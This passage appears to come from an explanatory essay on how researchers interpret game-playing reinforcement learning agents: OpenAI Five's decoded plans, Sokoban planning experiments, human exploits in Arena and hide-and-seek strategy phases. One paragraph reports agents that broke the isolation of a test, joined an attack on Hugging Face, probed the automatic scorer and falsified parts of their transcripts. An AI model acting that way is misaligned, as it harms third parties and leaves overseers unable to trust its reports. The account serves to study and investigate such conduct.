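They illustrate this with screenshots from the OG games. In a series labelled "flight", enemies close in on a hero and the death prediction rises sharply. The hero then narrowly escapes, and the prediction falls. In a series labelled "fight", the kill prediction rises as two of OpenAI Five's heroes approach an enemy.

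The high death prediction could still have been accurate even though the hero survived, since a hero with a 70% chance of dying survives three times in ten. Judging the predictions would require comparing them with outcomes across many similar moments, and Raiman and colleagues report scores for buildings but not for kills and deaths. The researchers picked the screenshots to illustrate what the method can display, so they don't show how accurate the predictions usually were.

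The "fight or flight" label also implies that the hero moved because of the danger, which the death prediction alone doesn't show. A falling prediction indicates that the danger has passed, but it would also fall if the enemies had given up and the hero had just kept walking. The danger caused the hero to move only if the policy used the same information when choosing its actions.

Even so, the death predictions could help explain why wounded heroes attacked with the boldness that impressed observers. Researchers could find every moment when a hero with little health attacked and check its predicted chance of dying just before. If that chance was usually low and most of these heroes survived, this would suggest that OpenAI Five could recognise which attacks were safe. If it was usually high, the policy attacked even though its hidden state indicated that the hero was likely to die, perhaps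 because it had learned that the likely kill was worth a death.

### Prediction and planning

Raiman and colleagues conclude that they found "empirical evidence of planning future objectives 30-90 seconds ahead of time". Their tests show that a decoder could often predict what OpenAI Five would attack. But accurate prediction doesn't require a plan, since one can also predict where a thrown ball will land from its position and speed. The decoded information would count as a plan only if it affected what the agent does.

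The decoders used the same method and the same kind of hidden state to predict which buildings the other team would destroy. OpenAI Five didn't control that team, so the information they found was a forecast, not OpenAI Five's plan. The information about its own attacks might also have been a forecast, especially since in self-play the other team was a copy that behaved in much the same way.

Another difficulty is that the visible situation may be enough to predict an attack. If five heroes are together in the middle lane and three of their opponents have just died, most Dota 2 players would expect them to attack the next tower. A decoder could make the same prediction using only positions and health, which the hidden state must contain in some form for the policy to play at all.

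As a baseline, researchers could train a second decoder on the 16,000 or so observed values instead of the hidden state. It would also need the observations from the last minute or so, because the hidden state contains traces of those. If the second decoder did just as well, the hidden state would add nothing to what one could work out from the game. Raiman and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They do compare earlier and later versions of the agent and show that training made upcoming attacks easier to read from the hidden state, but a network that only got better at summarising the current situation would produce the same improvement.

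There is also some reason to doubt that the hidden state held a plan for a whole minute. When OpenAI's training procedure corrected the network, it traced errors back through only 16 timesteps, or 2.1 seconds. The network could still carry information for longer, but no single correction could directly teach it to do so. It might have selected the top tower as the best target afresh at every timestep, based on the current situation, rather than storing a plan to attack it. As long as the situation changed slowly, its behaviour would look just as persistent.

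A third possibility, between the two in Berner and colleagues' question, is that the agent had learned habits that paid off later. Because training gave weight to rewards many minutes away, it could reinforce the habit of moving towards a tower after winning a fight. "The most damage in the next few seconds" would describe an agent with that habit poorly, but the agent wouldn't need to represent the later attack or compare it with alternatives, as someone making a plan would.

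In the Reddit thread, Raiman acknowledged that detecting and measuring long-term planning was "definitely confounded with other aspects of gameplay". Another user, Wivyx, had watched games that humans won and thought OpenAI Five seemed poor at anticipating its opponents. It didn't appear to suspect an ambush when enemies were missing, or to set a trap for a hero who kept returning to the same lane. OpenAI's suchenzang replied that it was hard to map how the system worked onto human reasoning. Even if OpenAI Five was poor at inferring what unseen opponents would do, it could still have planned its own tower attacks.

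The most direct test would be to alter the hidden state during a game until the decoder predicted an attack on the top tower instead of the middle one, leave the game itself unchanged, and see where the heroes went. If they headed for the top tower more often than after random changes of the same size, the information would be influencing their actions. Raiman and colleagues report no such intervention. Other researchers later did something similar with agents in a much simpler game.

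### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. Like OpenAI Five, the agent used a recurrent network and was model-free, meaning that its designers hadn't given it a model of the game in which to try out moves.

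Bush and colleagues set three conditions for calling this planning. The agent had to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acted. Raiman and colleagues' results mostly concern the first condition.

To look for plans, Bush and colleagues trained decoders to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, or push a box off it, and in which direction (up, down, left or right). The agent's hidden state has the same layout as the board, so each decoder used only the 32 numbers for a single square. Each had only 160 parameters and computed little more than weighted sums of those numbers. Such a simple decoder is less able to compute the answer itself than the multi-layer networks that Raiman and colleagues used.

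As a baseline, Bush and colleagues also trained decoders of the same kind on the board itself, and these did far worse than those trained on the hidden state. Everything in Sokoban is visible and nothing is random, so a powerful enough decoder could in principle work out a solution from the board. The comparison therefore suggests that the agent's network had already worked out much of the solution.

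In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. The network updated its hidden state three times per step, which gave it 15 extra updates. During these updates, the decoders' predictions of the agent's later moves got steadily better. Only the hidden state changed during this time, so the improvement can't be explained by changes on the board. In some examples, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, then switch to a longer one when the first wouldn't work.

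They then tested whether these apparent plans affected the agent's behaviour. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. Each decoder had learned a list of 32 weights for each answer, such as "never" or "left". To change the plan, the researchers added these weights to the hidden state:

new state of a square = old state + weights for the chosen answer

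The researchers added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, so confusing the agent wasn't enough. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with weights from untrained decoders, scaled to a similar size. They used 200 puzzles about the agent's own route and 200 about the route of a box, and tested each of the network's three layers separately.

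| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: trained weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot between sets. Disturbing the squares on the short route sometimes seems to have been enough to send the agent the other way. But the trained weights did better in every case, and by a wide margin for the agent's own route. The result for boxes in the first layer is the least convincing. Overall, the experiment is good evidence that the agent used the information the decoders had found, which Raiman and colleagues couldn't show for OpenAI Five.

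Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained part of how a Sokoban network plans. They found that certain parts of the hidden state represent pushing a box in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. This lets researchers describe what the network computes as well as predict what it will do.

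These studies show that a recurrent network can learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI Five plans, but doesn't prove it. A single bad move in Sokoban can do so much damage that an agent has much to gain from looking ahead. In Dota 2, by contrast, an agent can often recover from a mistake, its opponents can spoil a detailed plan within seconds, and it receives new information 7.5 times a second. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

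The experiment would also be harder to carry out on OpenAI Five. Researchers could tell from the Sokoban network's layout which numbers belonged to which square. Each OpenAI Five hero's hidden state has 4,096 numbers with no such map, and a team attack involves five separate hidden states. Changing one hero's state might send that hero to the top tower alone, where it would see that its teammates were elsewhere and turn back. Researchers would have to try changing one state, several states and all five, and run each version many times because the policy draws its actions at random.

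Simulating such an agent's behaviour in a learned model of its environment may be an easier way to predict what it will do than reading its internal state. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared the two approaches. It found that the internal plans of agents with a built-in planning procedure were much more useful for prediction than the raw internal activity of other agents. OpenAI Five had no such procedure, so its decoders had to rely on raw internal activity. A simulation might predict its next tower attack as well as a decoder does, but it would not show whether the agent had planned the attack.

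### Agents that reason in words

Some newer agents write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can read it without a decoder. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to message one another, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, a much more specific purpose than any decoder's output showed for a tower attack. But some records were missing, and agents had falsified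 parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though the investigators found only small, obvious cases. There was also too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Even in an accurate transcript, the written reasoning, like a decoder's prediction, can match what an agent does next without having caused it. Investigators could check this by changing the reasoning partway through a task and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

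## What playing against and alongside OpenAI Five revealed

OpenAI Five trained almost entirely by playing against copies of its own policy. Random starting conditions made these games more varied, but both teams still played in much the same way. If the copies never bypass a fight to attack an undefended building, self-play does little to teach them to defend against that attack, and someone who watches only self-play won't discover this weakness. A human opponent can try the attack and, if it works, repeat it in the next game.

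### Beating the one-against-one bot

People found such gaps in OpenAI's 2017 bot for one-on-one Dota 2. On 7 August that year it beat Blitz and two active professionals, who all agreed that Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, would work out how to defeat it. Three days later Sumail lost to it 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI also set up the bot at that year's International and let visitors use any means they liked to beat it. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of method that worked:

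- Creep pulling: the player drew the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, again and again, until dozens were chasing the player around the map. The bot's tower slowly wore down and fell.
- Early speed: the player bought two items, Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, that gave a large speed advantage at the start. This allowed a quick kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get another.
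- Early spells: several strong players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five Razes, a damaging spell, in quick succession.

Landing that many Razes takes a lot of skill and would beat many good human players too, so it is weak evidence of what the bot had failed to learn. Creep pulling is much better evidence because the player wins without outfighting the bot.

The early items resemble the magic wand that Pajkatt had used to heal himself after luring the bot into a fight. OpenAI noted that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but had never faced an opponent with an early wand. Anyone who watched only its other games would have thought this skill was more general than it was.

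Not every strange tactic worked. A player called SirActionSlacks failed to distract the bot by rushing it with couriers. Opponents also discovered things the bot did well. Sumail pointed out that it cast Razes from where its enemy couldn't see them, which stopped the enemy's wand from gaining a charge. OpenAI's staff hadn't known the game worked this way.

OpenAI expected that it could fix each weakness in the one-on-one game much as it had dealt with Pajkatt's wand. For the five-on-five game, it thought it would need a system that could cope with new situations.

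### Two losses at The International

In August 2018 professional teams got their first chances to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. Team Secret lost its first private game in 17 minutes, then won the next two in 49 and 39 minutes. In a tweet reproduced in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), Brockman attributed the wins to Secret adjusting to OpenAI Five's style.

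The Register reported that three of OpenAI Five's heroes walked in circles at the start of the public match against paiN Gaming on 22 August. They soon recovered, and about a third of the way through the match, OpenAI Five was winning fights and collecting more gold than paiN. PaiN caught up by taking towers, although OpenAI Five still had more kills. After 52 minutes, paiN wiped out OpenAI Five's heroes and destroyed the ancient.

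During the game, OpenAI Five's heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair, which left paiN free to attack towers elsewhere. Training may help explain this, because Roshan's health varied randomly between training games and a hero had to visit the lair to find out whether he was easy to kill. In a normal match he starts with full health, so these visits waste time. OpenAI could have tested this explanation by continuing training with Roshan at full health and counting the visits.

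The Chinese team, made up of famous current and former professionals, won the next day in 46 minutes. According to *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018), one player gathered gold to strengthen his hero while his four teammates kept OpenAI Five busy. OpenAI Five did little to stop him, and by the end his hero was strong enough to help devastate the bots. Mike Cook, an AI games researcher who also plays Dota 2, called this a natural style for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for bots.

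Self-play may have left OpenAI Five unprepared for a hero who stayed out of fights for half an hour to get rich. Early versions favoured group fights, so their training games would seldom have included such a hero. One could test this by making one side of a self-play game leave most of its gold to a single hero and seeing whether the other side hunted him down.

PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) reported that in both games, OpenAI Five usually kept up with the humans in kills but rarely in gold. Killing a rich hero brings more gold than killing a poor one, so a team can kill many weak supports and still fall behind in gold. Both human teams also spent time trapping OpenAI Five's heroes in places where the heroes failed to find a way out.

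About 40 minutes into the second game, OpenAI Five had just killed four of the five human-controlled heroes, and all its own heroes were alive. A commenter in a Reddit thread started by gwern thought the whole team should then have attacked the barracks in the middle lane. Instead, two of its heroes, Axe and Lion, chased the last enemy hero towards the top of the map and killed him, which left only three heroes at the barracks. The humans then bought their heroes back within seconds of one another and defended against a divided team.

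This criticism is specific enough that anyone with the replay can check it. It matches Cook's comment, in the same article, that the bots took any kill they could see. But the commenter picked out this moment after OpenAI Five had lost, and people look harder for mistakes in a lost game. Similar chases may have gone unnoticed in its wins.

### Explaining the weakness in long games

Observers largely agreed that OpenAI Five fought well but handled long-term strategy badly. TechRadar's *Pro gamers defeat Elon Musk's AI bots in Dota 2* (2018) quotes a tweet in which Cook called the bots very good "moment-to-moment" but apparently bad at "macro-level decisions". The major match lengths that Berner and colleagues list seem to support this.

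| Period | Wins | Length of wins | Losses | Length of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2018 | 7 | 15–32 minutes | 5 | 36–52 minutes |
| October 2018–April 2019 | 12 | 17–49 minutes | 0 | None |

Up to August 2018, OpenAI Five won every game that ended within 32 minutes and lost every longer one. This doesn't prove that it lost those games because they were long. The humans shortened five of the seven wins by surrendering, and one of the losses was the Benchmark game in which the audience chose bad heroes for OpenAI Five. A team that wins fights but is slow to finish games would also lose long games, even if it planned well.

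The October games are more informative. OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium twice using line-ups from The International, and both games lasted more than 48 minutes. So within two months it could win long games against professionals, although Lithium may have been an easier opponent than paiN or the Chinese team.

The discount on future rewards probably wasn't the main cause of the August losses. gwern noted a tweet by Brockman saying that rewards now lost half their weight over 14 minutes. A half-life that long would require a horizon of about 20 minutes, longer than any OpenAI used to train OpenAI Five. Brockman probably meant the 14-minute horizon, which gives a half-life of just under ten minutes. Either way, distant rewards already counted for a lot.

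During the matches, commentators suggested that the system preferred a narrow but likely win to a large but uncertain one, so it couldn't take the risks it needed once it fell behind. *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* calls this a guess, and the reasoning isn't quite right. An agent trained only to win should take more risks when it's behind, because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. The shaped reward is a better explanation for caution, since OpenAI Five could also lose heroes and towers in a failed gamble.

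After the second loss, team member Filip Wolski told The Register that OpenAI had already lowered those smaller rewards, hoping the bots would concentrate on winning. If the rewards caused the chasing and the caution, either the reduction was too small or the policy hadn't yet adapted to it.

OpenAI blamed the losses on too little training, bugs and the remaining scripted logic. It also claimed that OpenAI Five had kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It's unclear how OpenAI knew this, because Brockman said in another tweet quoted by gwern that the win-probability output had got worse and wasn't reliable for these matches. He thought this was probably because the team had stopped training that output so they could concentrate on gameplay.

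When OpenAI Five beat OG the following April, OpenAI attributed the win to eight times more training compute. The extra training may well have improved its play in long games, but the Finals couldn't show whether the old weakness had gone, since OG lost both games, the second in 21 minutes.

### Four days against the public

OpenAI opened Arena to find out whether people could exploit OpenAI Five or beat it reliably. Thousands of teams, rather than one team with two games, could try whatever they liked from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI had switched off learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so every team played the same policy, and a method that worked once had a good chance of working again. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes the Swedish player Niklas "Wagamama" Högström as saying, "They are not learning, but we humans are." Players shared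 what they found on Reddit and Discord.

Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and that 29 of those teams beat OpenAI Five, 42 times in all.

| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five won a finished game | 4,075 |
| Humans abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| Humans won | 42 |

OpenAI Five's loss rate depends on how one treats the abandoned games:

- All games: 42 / 7,257 ≈ 0.6%
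- Finished games only: 42 / 4,117 ≈ 1.0%

The lower figure counts every game the humans abandoned as a loss. The higher one in effect assumes they would have won those games as often as the ones they finished. People usually quit when they were losing, sometimes straight after an unfavourable draft, so the lower figure is probably closer to the result if everyone had played on. Both figures mix casual players with professionals, and neither shows how well a strong team could do once it knew what worked.

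The first human win came after 459 games and more than six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in about 45 minutes. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, far above most Dota 2 players. Even the teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games, which implies they played about 175 in total.

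One team won ten games in a row. GamesBeat and WIN.gg count the shorter streaks differently, but the other 28 winning teams had at most 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Those single wins may have owed a lot to luck or to an unusually good game.

The team that won ten games in a row had almost certainly found something that worked, because luck is unlikely to explain the streak. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts, and a team with a 24% chance would do so less than once in a million. Thousands of teams took part, but very few had even a 24% chance of winning a game.

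ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the players avoided group fights and split up to attack along different lanes. They also killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base. Dota 2 makes a base's buildings much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes couldn't easily destroy the base by themselves.

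The team used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and then run away. It also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once OpenAI Five's ancient was exposed, OpenAI Five's heroes were slow to protect it, and the team could destroy it quickly.

Other winners used similar methods. Brockman told Vice that teams won by exploiting every weakness, slowly gathering resources and never giving OpenAI Five "a fair fight". Players concluded from Wagamama's win that the bots coped badly when opponents attacked several lanes at once. They also noticed that the bots never tried to destroy their own towers when these were about to fall, though doing so would have denied the humans some of the reward. Vice cautions that these observations come from one team's game.

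These methods resemble the way the Chinese team had won eight months earlier, by letting one hero get rich while OpenAI Five fought the others. In the meantime, OpenAI Five had played about 35,000 more years of Dota 2 and become much harder to beat, but it still had trouble with opponents who wouldn't fight on its terms. More self-play fixes this slowly if the copies rarely play that way, because they get little practice against it.

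Observers could easily overrate what OpenAI Five had learned, for example about invisibility. In 2018 PC Gamer admired how quickly it reacted when invisible enemies appeared, but that is a different skill from allowing for an unseen enemy who might be nearby. OpenAI Five also had less practice with invisibility than with most of the game, because OpenAI was still banning invisibility from its matches in June 2018.

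According to ONE Esports, Brockman thought OpenAI Five could learn to deal with invisibility through more training, whereas training couldn't remove the weaknesses in its scripted parts. But the scripted parts may have contributed to its trouble with invisibility, because players often counter invisible heroes with items that reveal them, and OpenAI's scripted rules chose which items to buy. To find out how much was due to the rules, one could give OpenAI Five's heroes a steady supply of these items and see whether the policy used them well.

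According to Brockman, no one found the kind of easy exploit that works on bots with hand-written strategies. The results partly support him, because the winners were very skilled and most won only once. But Arena lasted four days, and each attempt needed five people and often took most of an hour, so players could easily have missed a weakness that requires an unlikely sequence of moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a weakness of that kind in KataGo, a Go program that also learned by self-play and is stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained another program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it didn't play Go well in general. Its most effective attack was to surround a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, which KataGo didn't defend until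 it was too late. A strong amateur on the research team learned the method and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same idea. OpenAI Five's record in Arena therefore doesn't rule out a similar weakness, since volunteers searched for one only briefly and by hand.

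### Playing beside the agents

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, so self-play had also never given it a human partner. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match for The International in 2018, but assumed that the agents would need special training. It held one at the Finals in April 2019 without that training. Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, with three bots filling the remaining places on each team. OpenAI was surprised by how well it worked. The public then played 35,466 cooperative games in Arena, according to an OpenAI tweet reproduced by Packt Hub.

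That number shows how popular the mode was, but not how well the teams cooperated. The evidence for cooperation is mostly anecdotal. OpenAI's testers reported that they felt supported by the bots and enjoyed playing with them, but OpenAI chose which comments to publish.

Sheever's story about the hero who died helping her is also an anecdote, though a useful one. She joked that the hero must have assumed she knew what she was doing, when she obviously didn't. In training, a teammate who started a fight was a copy of the same policy and usually judged the odds well, so joining in was often a good choice. Joining in could get a hero killed when a human teammate misjudged the odds. If this is what happened, Sheever could reasonably expect the hero to help when she attacked, but couldn't count on it to recognise a bad attack.

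When a human teammate leaves for another part of the map, they can explain the move or agree to delay it, but OpenAI Five's policy had never learned to discuss its moves. OpenAI showed players some of the plans that its decoders predicted, which could warn them that a hero would probably attack a certain tower soon. The predictions didn't include the reason for the attack or whether the hero would still go if the human players went elsewhere. The decoders had also learned from games in which every teammate was a copy of the same policy, so their predictions may have been less accurate when some teammates were human.

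Researchers could test how well people understood their bot teammates by regularly asking them during a game where each bot would be in 30 seconds. The predicted plans would be visible in half the games and hidden in the rest. If players guessed no better after twenty games than after one, their feeling of being supported would depend little on being able to anticipate what the bots would do.

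## How researchers identified six phases in hide-and-seek

While human opponents exposed many of OpenAI Five's weaknesses, the hide-and-seek researchers worked mainly from self-play, and their agents played far more games than anyone could watch. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, put the total at nearly 500 million. Bowen Baker, the project's lead researcher, told him that this took five days, with around 4,000 games running in parallel. Watching them one at a time, at the speed the computers played them, would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

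The researchers divided this history into six phases and named each after its new strategy. The table shows how many episodes (complete games) the agents had played when each strategy appeared, according to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*.

| Phase | Team with the new strategy | Total episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Fort building | Hiders | About 25 million |
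| Ramp use | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders | After box surfing |

Press reports give different numbers, partly because the researchers reported some of theirs as intervals. The researchers wrote that ramp use came after another 75 million episodes and ramp defence 10 million later. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* treated the 75 million as a total, so it put ramp defence at about 85 million. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* put box surfing at almost 390 million and surf defence at 458 million. Strategies usually spread gradually during training, so some of the disagreement may be about how common a strategy has to be before it counts.

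### The first four phases

At first the agents moved clumsily back and forth. Then the seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away. In a typical episode from this phase, the hiders use the preparation time to get away from the seekers, who set off after them as soon as they can move. Neither side makes much use of the boxes and ramps.

All the agents shared one set of policy parameters, and each received information about which team it was on. "The hiders learned to run" is therefore shorthand for a change in how the policy controls hiders.

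Running away works badly against a competent seeker, which only has to keep one hider within its 135-degree cone of vision. The fixed walls offer some cover, but not always where the hiders need it. As the seekers got better at chasing, the hiders had more to gain from making their own cover.

In the fort-building phase, the hiders spend the preparation time dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. Sometimes they barricade the doorways of a room instead. Once the seekers can move, they can't see into the shelter or unlock the boxes. If the shelter stays closed, the seekers lose points for the rest of the game.

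In the third phase, a seeker moves a ramp against the hiders' shelter, climbs it and jumps inside. A well-built shelter no longer protects the hiders unless they also deal with the ramps.

The hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build, and lock them there before making their shelter. This took only about 10 million more episodes, compared with 75 million for the seekers to learn to use ramps. One likely reason is that the hiders could already drag and lock boxes, so they only had to do the same with ramps. The seekers had made little use of objects before they learned to use ramps.

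The researchers also tested a simpler version of the game, with less variation between episodes, in which the hiders pulled the ramp inside their shelter. Engadget described this behaviour as the fourth stage, and Quanta's pictures showed both ways of handling the ramp. Seekers can't reach a ramp inside the shelter, but they can still climb one locked at the edge of the play area, even though they can't move it, a difference that later became important.

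### Box surfing

The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last phase. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies had surprised them. Their expectation was reasonable because the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and the seekers couldn't move or unlock the ramps.

Training continued for another 270 million episodes, more than twice as many as it had taken to get that far, before the seekers found a way around the defence. In a typical episode from the fifth phase, the hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area and shut themselves in a shelter, leaving a box or two unused. A seeker drags one of these boxes to a locked ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grips the box underneath it, so that the box moves when it does, and rides it to the shelter. From the top of the box, the seeker can see over the walls or jump in.

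"We were probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge," Baker told Inverse. He told Quanta that the researchers hadn't expected it but found it exciting.

Box surfing wouldn't work in a real room. When a person standing on a box pulls on it, the box pulls back on them with equal force, and the two forces cancel out unless the person rocks or jerks the box so that it catches on the floor. To travel steadily, the person needs to push against something other than the box, such as the floor.

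The simulated agents don't have this problem, because they have no legs and don't push against anything. At each timestep, the policy chooses a force along each of two horizontal directions, and the simulation applies that force directly to the agent's body. It does so whether or not the agent is touching the ground. Gripping then binds the agent to the nearest object. With both rules in effect, agent and box move as a single body:

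(mass of agent + mass of box) × acceleration = F − friction

Here F is the force the policy outputs, and friction is the floor's drag on the box. A simulated agent's box slides whenever F exceeds the friction. F would be zero for a person on a real box, because the person and the box can only push each other.

The ramp defence helped make surfing possible. The hiders locked the ramps at the edge, where the seekers could still use them to climb onto a box. If the hiders had pulled both ramps into the shelter, as in the simpler game, the seekers would have had no way to get onto a box. The researchers may have thought the seekers were out of options partly because they expected seekers to take a ramp to the shelter and didn't consider that they could move a box to a locked ramp.

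Surfing may have taken 270 million episodes to appear because it requires a long sequence of actions. Dragging a box to the edge of the play area takes a seeker away from the hiders, and climbing onto the box achieves little by itself. The seeker gets a better reward only if it also grips the box and steers it to the right place. An agent that tries out actions partly at random will rarely complete all these steps, so training has few successes to reinforce.

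In the sixth phase, the hiders lock every box during the preparation time, including those they don't need, and then build their shelter. The seekers can still climb the ramps, but they have no loose box to bring to a ramp.

Anyone who had stopped training at 300 million episodes would have reported four phases. They could also have argued convincingly that no more would follow, because the hiders had locked the seekers' only tool.

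### Watching the games and tracking the objects

The researchers identified the phases by combining three kinds of evidence: recordings of episodes, the reward curve, and statistics about boxes and ramps.

The recordings show how the parts of a strategy fit together. When a hider drags a ramp away, locks it and then closes up a shelter, viewers can see the order of events and where everything ends up. The simulation treats the agents as spheres, but the animations show them as little jelly creatures with large heads, bright eyes and wide smiles. Quanta explained that the programmers did this to make the agents easy to observe and to suit the playful game. The design probably also makes it easier to read mischief or panic into them, though the faces contain no information about the policy.

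Because the two teams' rewards for hiding and seeking are equal and opposite, one curve shows both. The hiders' average reward should rise when they find a strategy that works and fall when the seekers learn to counter it. The researchers plotted the curve for each of three training runs, along with their average. The separate curves help because if agents in one run learn to use ramps long before those in another, the average shows one gradual change instead of two sharp ones.

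A turn in the reward curve shows that something has changed, but not what. For that, the researchers used eight statistics, which Ingmar Kanitscheider, one of the team, had designed for this environment. Four of them measured:

- the furthest that any box moved
- the furthest that any ramp moved
- how many boxes were locked at the end
- how many ramps were locked at the end

The other four measured the same things for the preparation phase alone, which helps show which team was responsible. If a ramp travels across the room while the seekers are frozen, a hider must have moved it. If ramps start to move further only after the preparation phase, the seekers are the more likely cause.

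*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* matches four of the phases to these statistics:

| Phase | Change in the statistics |
|---|---|
| Fort building | Boxes move much more, and hiders lock many more of them, during preparation |
| Ramp use | Ramps move more after preparation |
| Box surfing | Boxes move slightly more after preparation |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

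Ramp defence would show up as ramps moving further and ending up locked during the preparation phase. Chasing needs no objects, so its main sign is that agents still move and lock them very little.

The number of boxes locked during preparation shows how a curve relates to a phase. It rises when the hiders learn to build forts, because they lock the boxes they build with, and rises again much later when they learn surf defence. If an episode had seven boxes and a shelter needed three, the hiders would lock three when they were only building forts and all seven once they had learned surf defence.

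An increase from three locked boxes to seven could also mean that the hiders had started to build bigger shelters, so someone has to look at where the boxes are. If four of them stand unused outside the shelter, the hiders have locked them for some other reason. The seekers had recently started riding boxes, which suggests that the hiders locked the extra ones to prevent this. The curve helps show how common the behavior is, which a few recordings can't do. A researcher who sees hiders lock every box in one episode doesn't know whether they do this in most episodes or hardly ever.

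Box surfing left a much fainter sign in the movement statistics. These record only how far the furthest-moving box travelled, so surfing a box across the room doesn't raise them if another box travelled at least as far in the same period. Many episodes may also have contained no surfing, which would keep the average down. A researcher who had only the curves could easily have dismissed the slight rise as noise. This made box surfing, the strategy that surprised the researchers most, the hardest of the four to find without watching the agents.

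A high score on the box movement statistic doesn't imply fort building either. OpenAI trained another set of agents without competition and rewarded them for reaching game states they had seldom visited. In one version, only the boxes' positions counted, so the agents earned reward by moving boxes to new places. They moved the boxes around with no apparent direction.

The researchers read other curves in the same way. In a version of hide-and-seek with food, they tracked how much food the agents ate and related the changes to the phases.

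None of these methods involves examining the inside of the network. The researchers write that hiders "intentionally modify their environment", and training probably did strengthen this habit because of its later effect. But that doesn't show that a hider represents the finished shelter while it drags the first box. To find out, researchers would need to run tests like those Bush and colleagues ran on the Sokoban agent.

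### Why the hiders' reward kept falling

Surf defence is the hardest phase to identify from the reward curve. The hiders' reward should have recovered once they learned to stop box surfing, but it continued to fall. Someone looking only at the reward would conclude that the seekers were still improving and the hiders had found no counter-strategy.

The researchers think the likely reason is that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock all the boxes. An episode has three to nine boxes and two ramps, so hiders may have to deal with up to 11 objects in 96 timesteps. In that case, a lone hider has fewer than nine timesteps for each object, including the time it needs to move between objects, take the ramps to the edge and build a shelter. Three hiders who divide the work perfectly have about 26 timesteps for each object.

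Locking only some of the boxes may do little to stop surfing, because a seeker needs just one unlocked box. If a hider locks eight boxes out of nine, the statistics will show a big improvement even though the seekers can still surf.

The average reward can therefore fall while the defence is spreading. Suppose that one-third of episodes have one hider, one-third have two and one-third have three. At first, the seekers are still learning to surf, and they reach the shelter this way in 20% of episodes, whatever the size of the hiding team. Later they become skilled enough to succeed in 60% of episodes where they can find a loose box. By then, the teams of three lock every box, but the smaller teams always leave one. The overall rate of successful surfing is now

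(60% + 60% + 0%) / 3 = 40%

This is twice the earlier rate, so the hiders' average reward falls. Without the defence, the rate would have been 60%, and the reward would have fallen further.

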